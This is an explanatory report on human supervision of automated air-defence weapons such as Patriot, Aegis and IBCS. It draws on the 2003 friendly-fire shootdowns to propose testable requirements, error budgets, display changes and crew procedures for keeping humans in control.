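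On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered another update. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to complete it and called for a review every year. It is unclear from public sources whether the Pentagon issued the update, so the 2023 wording may no longer be in force.

The memorandum's definition of "controllability" might influence the new text. Trump wants military AI to have this property, which he defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". This is easier to test than "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it describes supervisory control. Patriot in automatic mode might well meet the definition, because it doesn't specify how much time the operator must have to act.

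A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) of Arizona wrote to the defence secretary that a rushed update could weaken safeguards and lead to friendly fire. He asked how the new directive would prevent it, including when an AI system only recommends the target. DefenseScoop (2026), which obtained the letter, described officials hurrying to meet the deadline. The update was still pending in late July, when *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for clearer definitions within the existing framework.

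Congress may add its own rule. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly had put a provision into the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority. The Science Diplomat reported that governments meeting in Geneva in November 2026 agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons but left open whether the rules would be binding.

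### The dispute over a flexible standard

Human Rights Watch (2023) found the revised directive inadequate. It welcomed some additions, such as further design constraints and review requirements. But senior officials could still waive the review, the key terms were still ambiguous, and Human Rights Watch considered some of the new definitions a step backwards.

Defenders of the directive answer that one policy has to cover very different weapons. A crew with 40 seconds to look at an aircraft can reasonably examine each target, but a crew facing a salvo of ballistic missiles cannot. The missiles might get through if the Pentagon required individual approval of every shot, and crews would have no reason to look at the aircraft if it allowed automatic fire everywhere. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the 2023 revision, called the directive's basic approach "sound" in an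 interview that CSIS quoted. According to Breaking Defense, he also told reporters that the directive does not prohibit developing any particular weapon.

Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues that AI cannot replace human judgement in close combat, but that autonomous weapons may work in "structured airspace", where sensors can easily tell objects apart. The Tornado is a strong counterexample, because Patriot's software took it for a missile in such airspace.

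Ramos's own experience also shows that having a human make the judgement guarantees little. As a Ranger platoon leader in Afghanistan in 2009, Ramos authorised fire on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team had all pointed to the same conclusion, much as three groups of Patriot operators agreed that there was a missile when there was none.

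The flexibility that Horowitz defends is reasonable for a policy covering the whole arsenal, but much harder to defend for a single weapon. For Patriot in a known mode, against a known kind of threat, someone could put numbers on what the crew must be able to do. The directive partly provides for this by requiring the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee "concrete, testable requirements" for all the non-AI elements of these weapons. Those elements would presumably include rule-based software such as Patriot's 1987 points system. But a programme could meet that duty with figures for the radar and the interceptor and none for the crew, and Human Rights Watch's complaint about ambiguity would still apply.

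Rules need to be enforced even when they are clear. In an October report by a congressional watchdog, officials said that weapons and other AI projects did not always closely follow the Pentagon's own AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

### Turning the phrase into measurements

The table breaks "appropriate levels of human judgment" into four statements that a test could prove false. They are illustrations and do not come from the Army's requirements for Patriot.

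| Requirement | How testers could measure it | Related duty in the directive |
|---|---|---|
| The operator can state the current mode and what the software will do next | Pause a simulated battle at unexpected moments, ask, and count correct answers | Show which actions belong to the operator and which to the system |
| The operator can see the grounds for a classification | Ask why the software chose the label, and compare the answer with its log | Make technology and data explainable to the people who use them |
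| The operator can stop an engagement within the time available | Time the crew from the first sign of an error to a completed stop | Give clear procedures for deactivating functions |
| The crew rejects at least a stated share of wrong recommendations | Mix wrong recommendations with correct ones and count the rejections before launch | Allow human judgement over the use of force |

Each requirement needs a pass mark and a set of test conditions. Operators who can name the mode during a quiet hour may get it wrong just after the battalion has put the launchers on standby, so testers would have to ask then too. Operators also need to see the criteria behind a classification, as well as its symbol. If the crew that shot down the Tornado could have seen how broad the criteria for an anti-radiation missile were, they would have had reason to doubt the label.

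Whether the system meets the time limit depends on its settings as well as on its crew. If the override time is 10 seconds and crews typically need 14 seconds to recognise an error and stop the launch, the system fails the requirement in automatic mode. A unit could fix this without new software by raising the override time to 20 seconds, but the delay might let a fast missile through.

If testers measured only the share of wrong recommendations that a crew rejects, a crew that refused to fire at anything would score 100%. Testers therefore also have to count how often the crew rejects correct recommendations and set a limit on that. If 40 real missiles arrive and the crew rejects 5% of the recommendations to engage them, two missiles go unopposed.

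None of the four requirements would have caught the main problem on the Gettysburg, where people made the wrong identification themselves. That case calls for another requirement, for example that operators can tell within a set time whether IFF and Link 16 are working. The directive already has a similar but more general requirement to provide feedback on system status.

### An error budget

A calculation can help set the share of wrong recommendations that a crew must reject. Suppose friendly aircraft make 500 flights past a battery during a campaign. On 1% of these flights, the software misclassifies the aircraft as a threat and recommends firing, and the crew catches 80% of these mistakes. These figures are invented, and Patriot's real rates may be very different.

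expected wrong engagements = flights × misclassification rate × (1 − catch rate)

= 500 × 0.01 × 0.20 = 1

The software makes five mistakes, the crew catches four, and the battery fires at one friendly aircraft. This is an average, so a particular campaign might have none or several. If the errors are independent of one another, the chance of at least one is about 63%. The result changes a great deal with the catch rate:

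| Crew's catch rate | Expected wrong engagements | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 99% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 92% |
| 80% | 1 | 63% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 95% | 0.25 | 22% |
| 99% | 0.05 | 5% |

The operator Hawley calls a warm body at the console belongs in the top row. Every row has the same software and the same formal statement that a human operator is in control, so someone who knows only those two things cannot tell whether to expect five wrong engagements or almost none.

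The calculation also works in reverse. If commanders will accept an average of 0.25 wrong engagements per campaign, and the software makes five mistakes per campaign, the crew has to catch 95% of them, which is the "stated share" in the table of requirements. Testers then need enough trials to tell a crew that catches 95% from one that catches 80%.

Measuring the catch rate once is not enough, because it may change when the software does. If a new build halves the misclassification rate to 0.5% and the crew still catches 80% of the errors, the expected number of wrong engagements falls to 0.5. But operators who see fewer mistakes may check less carefully. If their catch rate drops to 60%, the expected number returns to 1 (500 × 0.005 × 0.40), and friendly aircraft are no safer than before the update.

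Adding a second group of operators may help less than it seems. If the battalion independently caught 80% of the mistakes that the battery missed, the expected number of uncaught mistakes in the original example would fall from 1 to 0.2. But the battalion may make the same mistake as the battery, as it did near Karbala. If it caught only 10% of what the battery missed, the expected number would be 0.9.

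An average catch rate can also hide the cases that matter most. Suppose four of the five misclassified aircraft answer the radio challenge and the fifth can't because its transponder has failed, as the Tornado's probably had. A crew that spares the four and fires at the fifth has a catch rate of 80%, and more practice with aircraft that answer will not raise it. The catch rate for aircraft that don't answer is zero in this example, so testers would need to report it separately.

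## Revising the software so that the crew can check and stop it

Practice cannot supply evidence that is missing from a crew's screens. The software itself has to change, including what it shows, what it does by itself and how the crew can interrupt it. In late 2004, two groups told the Army roughly what to change in Patriot.

### The 2004 recommendations

Hawley's team reported to Major General Vane in October 2004. It asked the Army for more expert crews and a review of Patriot's automation, operator roles and command relationships. The aim was "effective" supervisory control, by which Hawley means that soldiers, not the software, ultimately decide whether to fire. A crew that approves whatever the software recommends does not meet this definition.

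A month later, the Defense Science Board recommended that Patriot move to "more of a 'man-in-the-loop' philosophy" that gave operators awareness and control of engagements. Hawley took this as support for his team's conclusions. Both groups wanted people to make the firing decision, but the terms they used imply different software designs. Supervisory control calls for better ways to watch and interrupt the software, while a man-in-the-loop design makes the software wait for an operator's decision before firing.

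SpaceNews quotes the board's view that more operator control would require "changes in software, displays and training". The board therefore evidently thought that keeping Patriot in semi-automatic mode, the easiest way for the Army to follow its advice, would not be enough. The Tornado case supports the board, because semi-automatic mode alone would probably not have prevented that shot.

A spokesman for Raytheon, which builds Patriot, told SpaceNews that the board had confirmed the system performed as designed. That may well be true, but it is not very reassuring if the design gave crews too few chances to catch a mistake.

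### What PDB-6 changed

The Army developed PDB-6 to correct many of the faults that had appeared in 2003. By autumn 2005 a unit was training to test it. Hawley describes its contents only as "wide-ranging software fixes", so it is unclear, for example, whether the Army narrowed the broad criteria that had led the software to misclassify a Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The test also covered a new battalion-level cell, the Fire Coordination Center, which might take over firing decisions from the existing cabins.

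Patriot's developers had long preferred to improve classification, using more artificial intelligence and non-cooperative target recognition, which identifies an aircraft from its own features and needs no radio reply. This could help an aircraft whose transponder is not working. But Hawley complained that the crew and software together still classified and identified tracks unreliably, and wrong engagements like those of 2003 occurred again in the PDB-6 test. Better classification can also make the remaining errors harder to catch. Hawley and colleagues cite Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman's finding that the more reliable automation is, the more harm it does when it fails.

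Work on classification continued in later builds. Raytheon (2015) announced that PDB-8 would be better at telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones and easier to operate, but this is the manufacturer's own description.

A new build cannot fix every problem. Hawley argues that a poor division of work between people and software may be impossible to correct once development is under way, and Patriot's developers had settled that division decades before PDB-6. Hawley compares Patriot with the Advanced Automation System, an American air traffic control project that failed after the government had spent more than $3.5 billion on it. Controllers were reluctant to accept the system, and tests suggested that it might be too unreliable to use.

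### Which steps to automate

"Automatic" can describe several different jobs. A model that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000 separates four of them: acquiring data, analysing it, deciding and acting. Designers can automate each to a different degree. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, use the model for operators who supervise several uncrewed vehicles. Patriot's steps fit it roughly like this:

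| Job | Patriot's version | Why software does it | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquire data | Search and tracking | No operator could steer the radar beam quickly enough | Interference produces a false track |
| Analyse | Classification and identification | Software applies the same rules to every track within seconds | An unusual aircraft gets the wrong label |
| Decide | Ranking threats and choosing when to fire | A salvo can arrive faster than people can sort it | The software acts on the wrong label, or the crew approves it |
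| Act | Launch and guidance | Interception needs precise timing | Little time remains to reverse a mistake |

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also proposed tests for how far to automate a job: how reliable the automation is, how bad a failure would be, how it affects the operators' workload and awareness, and whether they will become complacent or lose their skills. Missile guidance passes these tests easily, but in 2003 Patriot's classification of targets failed the first two because it was unreliable and its mistakes could kill friendly pilots.

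People cannot sort radar returns by hand fast enough to take over classification, but a crew can add information the software may lack, such as which aircraft are due back and by what route. This suggests leaving classification automatic but requiring a person's decision before the software fires on a target whose classification is weakly supported. That would delay the response to those targets, which may be the most urgent.

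Designers also have to consider what job remains for the operator. One old approach, which Hawley and colleagues trace to the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis, was to give the machine everything it could do and leave people the tasks that were too hard or too expensive to automate. Those tasks may be too much work or too little, and they may not form a job that anyone can understand. Even highly motivated people struggle to watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little is happening on it. Requiring them to keep a log does not solve this, because they can fill it in without thinking about what the entries mean.

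A more sensible arrangement might put an operator in charge of identification for the whole shift, with the software helping. That operator would already know the traffic when a doubtful track appeared. But the work would be continuous, and crowded airspace could easily contain more tracks than one person can follow.

### Settings between the two modes

*Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense* (Hawley, 1994) proposed a way to add decision points ten years before the recommendations to Vane. Patriot's logic would consist of visible if-then rules, and the crew would choose which rules the computer applied and which they applied themselves. The level of automation could then lie anywhere between semi-automatic and automatic.

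The crew could divide the work with the software by function or by track. For instance, operators might identify some or all aircraft almost manually and let the software engage automatically once they had settled a track's identity. If the battle became too busy, they could hand more work to the software and take it back later. In quiet periods, planners could rewrite rules that had worked badly without waiting for a new software build.

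This would give crews many more ways to influence an engagement, but somebody would have to choose a setting, enter it and remember to change it. Hawley cites Kirlik's finding that whether this kind of help improved performance depended most on the operator's strategy for managing it. A crew without a good strategy might be better off with two modes.

More settings also give operators more to lose track of. The tactical director near Karbala apparently overlooked one intermediate setting, automatic fire for ballistic missiles. Rewriting rules between battles could send a unit into combat with logic that nobody had tested with a crew.

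There is little evidence for such flexible schemes in air defence. Hawley and colleagues mention a 1996 experiment in which operators did better when they could reassign a function than when the assignment was fixed. Hawley planned to study the question with an air-defence simulator, but the money ran out before the team finished the prototype it needed. He said he was not sure the idea would solve the problems of lost awareness and fading skills.

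### Showing the evidence and the doubt

According to Hawley, the Army now encourages trainees to query Patriot's software to confirm or reject a classification, and teaches them how. The query is useful only if the answer contains something the crew can check. For the Tornado, a useful display would have shown the speed, height and heading that matched the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and how many other objects could also match. It would also have shown that the aircraft had not answered the encrypted challenge and that the battery had no unencrypted codes loaded.

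How much of this a crew could read depends on the time available, and accounts of the Tornado disagree about how long that was. The British board put it at about a minute and Hawley's 2007 account at less than 10 seconds, though the two figures may be measured from different moments. An operator could perhaps call the neighbouring battery in a minute, but could read only a line or two of text in 10 seconds. Hawley warned in 1994 that operators would have no time to open extra displays and browse through them. The display therefore needs to show the reasons for a label next to the label, which means leaving out most of the data.

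Designers can ask experts which items to keep on the display. *Information Detail and Display Concepts for Critical Decisions in Ballistic Missile Defense*, a study of displays for operators who monitor a largely automated process, includes design engineers' ratings of how important each item in a track-data window is. But a display based on a general ranking could omit an item that matters only in a rare case. For example, before March 2003, experts might not have ranked missing Mode 1 codes near the top.

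Showing the software's uncertainty as a percentage is harder than it sounds. SpaceNews reports that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of major combat in 2003. Patriot crews engaged nine ballistic missiles. Suppose, using invented rates, that one sortie in ten passed within range of a Patriot radar and that the software labelled one in 1,000 of those aircraft as a ballistic missile.

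false missile labels = 41,000 × 0.1 × 0.001 ≈ 4

share of missile labels that are wrong = 4 ÷ (4 + 9) ≈ 31%

The software would classify 99.9% of the aircraft correctly, yet nearly a third of its missile labels would be false. A display that showed "99.9%" beside a missile label would badly mislead the crew. A better figure would account for the amount of friendly traffic that day, but it would depend on someone's estimate of enemy launches and could be far off on the first day of a war.

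### Making the mode clear and stopping simple

Hawley and colleagues recommend, as the Pentagon's directive does, that a system make clear who is in charge of an action. They also recommend immediate feedback on each command, but that would have come too late for the tactical director near Karbala. An operator who sees "automatic" and "standby" on a panel still has to work out that "ready" means "launch", so the system has to show a warning that names the target before the operator gives the command.

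Such warnings take up attention even when nothing is wrong. If the same message appears every time a crew readies a launcher, operators will soon stop reading it. An "Are you sure?" prompt has this weakness too, and it adds a second or two to every real engagement. The prompt makes most sense for commands that would cause a launch, and very little for commands that would prevent one.

A stop command should be a single action with no confirmation prompt. Hawley and colleagues advise making simple physical tasks as error-proof as possible, for example by replacing a long series of keystrokes with a click. It also helps if a mistaken stop does little damage. In the 1987 software, switching off the radar ended every engagement at once, so a crew with one doubtful target among several real ones had good reason to hesitate. A reversible hold on a single track would be easier to use in time.

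Instead of using the standby arrangement of 2003, the software could keep holding each target after the launchers become ready, until an operator releases it. The Karbala order would then have been harmless. But the extra step would delay every shot at a real missile, and a crew in a hurry might learn to release all the targets together without looking at them.

### Warning that an identification source has failed

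Automatic systems can hide their own faults. Hawley and colleagues cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out that an automatic controller can keep correcting for a growing problem until it is too late for anyone to step in. She argued that gradual failure, which engineers often want, is harder to notice, and that an automatic system should signal clearly when it is heading for failure.

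Patriot's 1987 software skipped the last identification challenge when the radio equipment was out of order. A safer revision would suspend automatic fire at aircraft until the crew had acknowledged the fault. This has a serious drawback in war, because an enemy could slow the battery's fire by jamming or damaging the identification equipment.

Alarms are less useful for frequent faults. On the Gettysburg, the crew would probably have stopped noticing an alarm for each loss of Link 16, and a new watch might have silenced it along with the rest. A standing notice beside every unknown track, stating that IFF was unreliable, would have been harder to miss at the change of watch. Somebody would have had to remove it after a repair, though, or the crew might have gone on ignoring good information.

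Neither warning would have helped the Tornado much, because the fault was probably in the aircraft. A green light showing that the crew's own equipment worked might even have made the Tornado look more hostile, because the crew would have had more reason to treat its failure to reply as significant. The display would have to explain that a working challenge does not show whether the other aircraft's transponder works.

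### Unusual cases and saturation attacks

Many of these problems stem from the brittleness that Hawley's early studies found in Patriot's algorithms. The software's rules sort objects into categories, and an object that falls between categories still gets a label. Hawley thinks Patriot's developers were wrong to expect automation to remove many human performance problems and reduce the need for training. The Army then assumed that operators would make up for known classification errors, but never tested whether they could.

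Adding rules helps with cases that someone has already seen. Developers could write a rule for a returning aircraft that descends like an anti-radiation missile, but it may not cover a different aircraft that fails in a new way. The software may also not flag the case as unusual. This is the best argument for keeping a person involved, though that person has to know enough to recognise the case without the software's help.

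Too much checking also endangers people. Hawley warns that when many ballistic missiles arrive at once, operators who trust the software too little may prevent it from doing its job. Suppose 20 missiles approach, the battery has 60 seconds to launch against all of them, and one operator needs 6 seconds to check each target. The operator can approve only 10, so the battery does not fire at the other 10. Checking only the four most doubtful tracks takes 24 seconds, and the software can engage the other 16 immediately.

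The second arrangement looks much better, but it relies on the software to pick out the doubtful tracks. The Tornado matched the criteria for its false label, so software that used only those criteria to identify doubtful tracks might have placed it among the 16. A separate test could help, such as requiring a check of any track near a friendly return route, but attackers could then try to send missiles along that route.

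People who accept the saturation argument still disagree about how far it applies. Philip Coyle, the former testing director, told SpaceNews that Patriot operators could probably have more say without adding much time. Air University's *Human-Machine Teaming and the Human-Technology Interface* summarises a 2025 thesis in which Michael Brode argues that military platforms must keep a person in the loop to complete the attack sequence. Brode's rule is hard to justify when a battery faces a salvo like the one above. Coyle's view seems right for 2003, when Patriot crews engaged few ballistic missiles, but it would be a poor guide to a war in which dozens arrive together with drones and cruise missiles. A battery's crew therefore needs to be able to change how much it checks, and automatic fire at ballistic missiles should not stay on just because nobody has switched it off.

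### What operators decide in IBCS

The Defense Science Board wrote that poor links between sensors could leave a Patriot battery "very much alone". The Army's main answer is the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), made by Northrop Grumman. *Army Modernization* (2025), a report by GAO, which audits the government for Congress, describes IBCS as software that joins sensors and weapons into one fire-control network. Its early development suffered from poor software performance and changing requirements. The Army planned to equip two Patriot battalions a year until 16 had the system.

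IBCS lets a crew use information from radars other than its own. In 2003, a second sensor might have followed the Tornado from Iraq, or shown that there was no ballistic missile near Karbala. But the software has to work out which reports from different radars belong to the same object. If it merges two aircraft into one track, or treats a single faulty report as two confirmations, the operator's picture may look more certain than it is. Showing which sensors contributed to a track would help, although it would give a busy operator more to read.

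People still have a good deal to do when they use the network. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, which campaigns for missile defence, lists surveillance, identification, weapon management and engagement among the jobs that soldiers perform with IBCS. Pierce's (2025) account for the Army, *U.S. Army Conducts Missile Flight Test with Integrated Battle Command System*, describes a flight test in which soldiers used it to track, identify and destroy two cruise missiles. It is less clear how much each soldier decided. The U.S. Army's *IBCS And The Future Of Offensive And Defensive Integrated Fires* refers to "automated engagement or rapid-human decision", which allows either the software or a person to make the decision.

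Barone (2026), in *Lighter, more mobile*, reports on a Northrop Grumman briefing at which executive John Ferko said that operators can set rules for a whole class of threat. For example, they might decide that "all theatre ballistic missiles are bad", set the system to handle them automatically, and supervise from "on top of the loop". Barone adds that people keep ultimate control and can concentrate on harder decisions.

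This is close to the arrangement Patriot had near Karbala. Because Ferko's rule covers missiles as a class, it does not protect a friendly aircraft that the software misidentifies as a missile, though few would dispute the rule itself. Better sensor data should make such errors rarer, but operators still need time to notice the rest.

In 2025, a company spokesperson gave Army Technology a similar account, describing "almost a semi autonomous mode" in which the system makes recommendations and launches "unless you deny it". By the Pentagon's definitions, this is probably an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, because the software launches when nobody responds. A buyer who hears the spokesperson's label might expect the software to wait for approval.

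The company also presents automation as a way to use smaller crews. According to Barone, the basic IBCS engagement centre has two operators, and a connected tent adds ten more. A smaller crew is cheaper and harder for an enemy to find, but it has fewer people to question a label while others run the battle. GAO reports that the Army's approach allows quarterly software updates, so the division of work could change several times during one operator's posting.

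### Counter-drone control at Falcon Peak

Small drones create a different identification problem. US Northern Command held an exercise called Falcon Peak 26.2 in the Arizona desert in September 2026. Vincent (2026), in *What’s unique about Northcom’s Falcon Peak 26.2 counter-drone exercise*, reports that at least 20 vendors connected their equipment to Lattice, command software from the defence company Anduril, and supplied it with sensor data, radar tracks and targeting data. Some brought drones that intercept other drones, and others brought shotgun-based weapons.

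A Northern Command spokesperson told reporters that the forces had to tell friendly drones from unfriendly ones, and an adversary's drones from hobbyists' drones. They also had to stay within US law. A hobbyist's drone may be neither friendly nor hostile, so the categories in a wartime air-defence system do not fit it well. A person may need to decide whether the law allows any response before anyone considers how to shoot.

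Vincent describes how information reaches Lattice, but not who authorises each interception. Outsiders can therefore learn more from the exercise about connecting equipment than about human control. Robert Fletcher, who leads the test range's sensor team, says the goal is "plug-and-play" equipment that units can buy, move and use with the same command software. That would make it easier to replace a poor sensor. It could also give a crew a new sensor whose typical mistakes nobody on the shift has learned to recognise, while the screen looks unchanged.

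## Writing the crew's procedures and training people to use them

A crew that sees a label is doubtful still has to know whether it may hold fire, whom to ask and how long it can wait. Written procedures should settle this before the battle, because nobody can work it out in the seconds before a launch. Training then determines whether the crew can follow the procedures under pressure and cope when the procedures don't fit the situation.

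### What the procedures have to settle

The rules in the middle column of this table are invented examples, and the Army's own may differ.

| Question | Example of a rule | Likely result without a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Which mode may the crew use against which threat? | Automatic fire only at ballistic missiles, and only during a missile warning | A battery stays in automatic mode because nobody has switched it off |
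| Who may authorise a shot? | The battalion's tactical director, or the battery's officer if the battery is under attack and the battalion does not answer | Two people each assume that the other is deciding |
| What must the crew check before accepting a classification? | The list of friendly return routes and one source outside the battery | The crew approves the symbol on the screen |
| Which words order an engagement? | "Engage" and the track number, and no other phrase | An order to prepare causes a launch |
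| What happens when a sensor or link fails? | The crew suspends automatic fire at aircraft and disregards missing IFF replies | The crew takes silence as a sign of hostility |
| What must one watch tell the next? | The mode, launcher status, current faults and friendly flights due back | The new watch trusts broken equipment |

A rule about switching modes has to cover switching back. Drzymala and colleagues point out that operators can lose track of the situation if they adjust a setting and then don't return to the correct mode.

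To check a classification, a crew needs information that the software did not use to make it. The Tornado's descent matched the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, so a crew that rechecked its speed and flight path would probably have confirmed the wrong label. Checking the published rules for returning aircraft, or calling the neighbouring battery, might have revealed the error.

Most of the Patriot soldiers Drzymala and colleagues interviewed did not consider identification a problem as long as crews followed the procedures. Some pointed out that the process has built-in redundancy, so no soldier has to identify a track alone. This redundancy is reassuring only if the soldiers who agree on an identification have separate evidence for it. The three groups of operators near Karbala may not have had separate evidence.

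The order to engage needs a phrase that means nothing else, and no other order should be able to cause a launch. "Bring your launchers to ready" was not an order to engage, but it could cause a launch. A safer procedure would require the battery to state the order's effect in its reply, for example that the launchers will fire as soon as they are ready. The reply takes a few seconds, which a director preparing for a possible attack can usually spare.

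A rule for equipment faults has to specify who declares the fault, what the crew may still do and who lifts the restriction. It also has to be linked to the handover rule so that the incoming watch learns of any fault, since the Gettysburg's new watch never heard that IFF was failing.

### Who could fire after 2003

After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force withdrew Patriot crews' authority to fire, even in self-defence. This moved the decision to people who were more likely to know which friendly aircraft were returning. Both Patriot crews had lacked that knowledge. But Hawley thinks the change effectively took Patriot out of use, because a ballistic missile often leaves no time to ask for approval. American crews launched no more Patriots in that war, but no more ballistic missiles came within their reach, so nobody found out whether approval would have arrived in time.

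Even when there is time to get outside approval, it may add no evidence to the decision. If a battery reports a ballistic missile and the Air Force controller has no other information on the track, the controller can only approve or reject the battery's label.

Hawley considers the most important of the Army's own changes to be its acceptance that the system is not always right. The Army also added oversight of engagement decisions along the chain of command, put incidents like those of 2003 into training, and taught crews to question the software's classifications.

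It also replaced the standby arrangement with a software feature called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). When Weapon Safe is on, the launchers can stay ready, but operators must explicitly consent to each engagement. If Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown is correct, this feature would have made the tactical director's order harmless.

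A crew can forget that Weapon Safe is on, just as it could forget about the standby arrangement, but the likely mistake is failing to fire at a real missile rather than firing by accident. The procedures therefore have to specify when to turn Weapon Safe off.

Hawley's team found design and procedure more closely connected than it had expected, because changes to the equipment kept leading to new procedures and more training. The team also concluded that Patriot's problems came more from the lack of a well-defined way of working along the whole chain of command than from the design of any one piece of equipment.

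### From two people in a van to a battalion team

The Army's most ambitious change to that way of working was the Fire Coordination Center, which it tried out alongside PDB-6 in 2006. It was part of the battalion's command post, and Hawley compares it to the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser. If it worked, its team would take over the firing decision from the battery and battalion cabins. Hawley writes that by trying it, the air-defence branch implicitly accepted that having "two people inside a van" conduct engagements was no longer viable.

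The Army had to show that the centre's team understood the situation better than the existing crews, that its decisions were more accurate as a result, and that it could make them in time. These aims conflict because more people and sources of information can improve the team's understanding, but people need time to report to one another and settle disagreements.

Moving the decision to the battalion would not have been enough alone. Near Karbala, the battalion's command centre already took part in the decision, and it made the same mistake as the batteries. The new team also depended heavily on its network. If the data link breaks, two operators in a battery's cabin still have their own radar, but a battalion team may have very little information.

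It is unclear whether the centre met either condition. In 2007, Hawley listed it among the beneficial changes that were coming. Twelve years later, Drzymala and colleagues described Patriot crews still working from the two kinds of cabin and did not mention the centre. The Army may have dropped the centre or carried the idea over into IBCS.

### A ten-second budget

A simple time budget shows when a second opinion stops being practical. Suppose a crew has ten seconds from the moment a track appears, and the steps take these invented times:

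| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| The software displays the track and its label | 1 second |
| The first operator notices and understands it | 3 seconds |
| A second operator checks the label against another source | 4 seconds |
| The officer gives the order and the assistant presses the switch | 2 seconds |
| Total | 10 seconds |

Everything except the check takes six seconds, so:

time left for the check = time available − 6 seconds

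| Time available | Time left for the check | What the crew can do |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 54 seconds | Check the label and call a neighbouring battery |
| 10 seconds | 4 seconds | Just finish the check |
| 8 seconds | 2 seconds | Start the check but not finish it |
| 6 seconds | None | Accept or reject the label as it stands |

The first two rows roughly match the British board's and Hawley's accounts of how long the crew that shot down the Tornado had to act. A better procedure could have made a large difference if the board is right, but if Hawley is right, the crew could hardly have finished even a quick check.

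Crews take longer in some engagements than in others. If the whole sequence takes ten seconds on average, a crew with exactly ten seconds will run out of time in about half of all engagements. If the times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two seconds, the crew must have 14 seconds to finish in about 98% of engagements. If the procedure also requires Air Force approval that takes another five seconds, the average rises to 15.

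The crew can save time by working in parallel. If the second operator starts checking as soon as the track appears, without waiting for the first to understand it, the sequence takes seven seconds (1 + 4 + 2). Another advantage is that the second operator starts before hearing what the first one thinks. But with several tracks on the screen, the second operator may check the wrong one.

The procedures also have to cover cases in which the crew has no time to check a track. The choice of mode determines in advance whether the software fires at an unchecked track, so the commander can weigh the risks over hours instead of leaving the crew to weigh them in seconds. A commander might accept an unchecked shot at an apparent ballistic missile heading for a city, but forbid one at any track on a route that friendly aircraft use.

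### How the Army and Navy use similar software

In *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compare the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. They argue that the two services taught their crews very different attitudes to similar software.

| | Army Patriot | Navy Aegis |
|---|---|---|
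| Setting in which the software fires unless someone stops it | Automatic engagement mode | "Auto-Special" doctrine |
| Official preference | A 2002 Army manual made automatic mode the default | Training and doctrine favoured decisions by the crew |
| Identification | Two operators at the battery's consoles | Several qualified officers and enlisted sailors |
| Attitude to the equipment | Crews learned to trust it | A 1991 Navy manual warned that IFF might be faulty |

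An Aegis "doctrine" is a set of conditions that the crew can switch on. One doctrine sends IFF challenges automatically within a chosen area, another assigns identities, and a third removes false tracks such as those caused by weather. The crew can therefore automate some of these jobs and not others. This resembles the settings between manual and automatic that Hawley proposed for Patriot in 1994.

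The 2002 Army manual also helps to explain which mode Patriot crews expected to use in Iraq a year later. But Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents, which they do not specify, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement of a wrongly identified track. This description fits the Tornado incident. If the description is correct, the Army's habit of trusting the system affected crews even when an engagement required their approval.

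The Navy's scepticism did not prevent mistakes either. In July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the software correctly identified a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, USS Stark, the year before. If the crew had been in the habit of trusting the software, as Patriot crews were, they might not have shot down the airliner.

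The Navy's 1991 manual also shows how hard it is to turn scepticism into a rule. The Navy warned crews that the IFF equipment might be broken, and advised those that got no reply to bring as many aircraft as possible to the contact. But if time was short and they could not get the correct reply, the manual said, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". The Gettysburg's crew made a similar inference a month after the Georgetown study came out, though no public evidence shows that the manual influenced them.

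The comparison is good evidence that procedures and training can change how people use similar software, but weak evidence about which approach is safer. It rests on a few shootdowns in very different circumstances, and much of the case for the Navy's approach comes from instructions in its manuals, which crews may not have followed at sea.

*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) reports that the Navy studied its own failure for more than ten years and reached two main conclusions. Aegis operators had to learn to adapt their decisions to ambiguous situations, and ships had to train whole teams as well as individuals.

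### What Patriot soldiers worry about

Drzymala and colleagues interviewed 29 soldiers to find out which problems Patriot crews thought most harmful. Fifteen were operators with an average of 2.9 years' experience, eight were trainers with an average of 13 years, and four were evaluators with about ten. The other two, both trainers, described how the crew runs an air battle.

The researchers had already picked eight problems from earlier studies and discussed them with staff at the Army's air-defence school. Each soldier sorted eight cards, one for each problem, by how badly the problem could damage a mission. The worst problem scored 8 and the least harmful scored 1. The soldiers then explained their choices and discussed possible causes, consequences and training. The researchers also observed nine training sessions and reviews. They left three soldiers out of these scores:

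| Problem | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete understanding of how the system works | 6.9 | 1.6 |
| Inability to understand and combine critical information | 5.6 | 1.5 |
| Insufficient understanding of one's own role in the battle | 5.1 | 2.1 |
| Attentional tunnelling (fixing on one thing and neglecting the rest) | 4.8 | 2.1 |
| Insufficient mode awareness | 4.3 | 1.8 |
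| Difficulty identifying tracks | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Automation bias | 3.0 | 2.2 |
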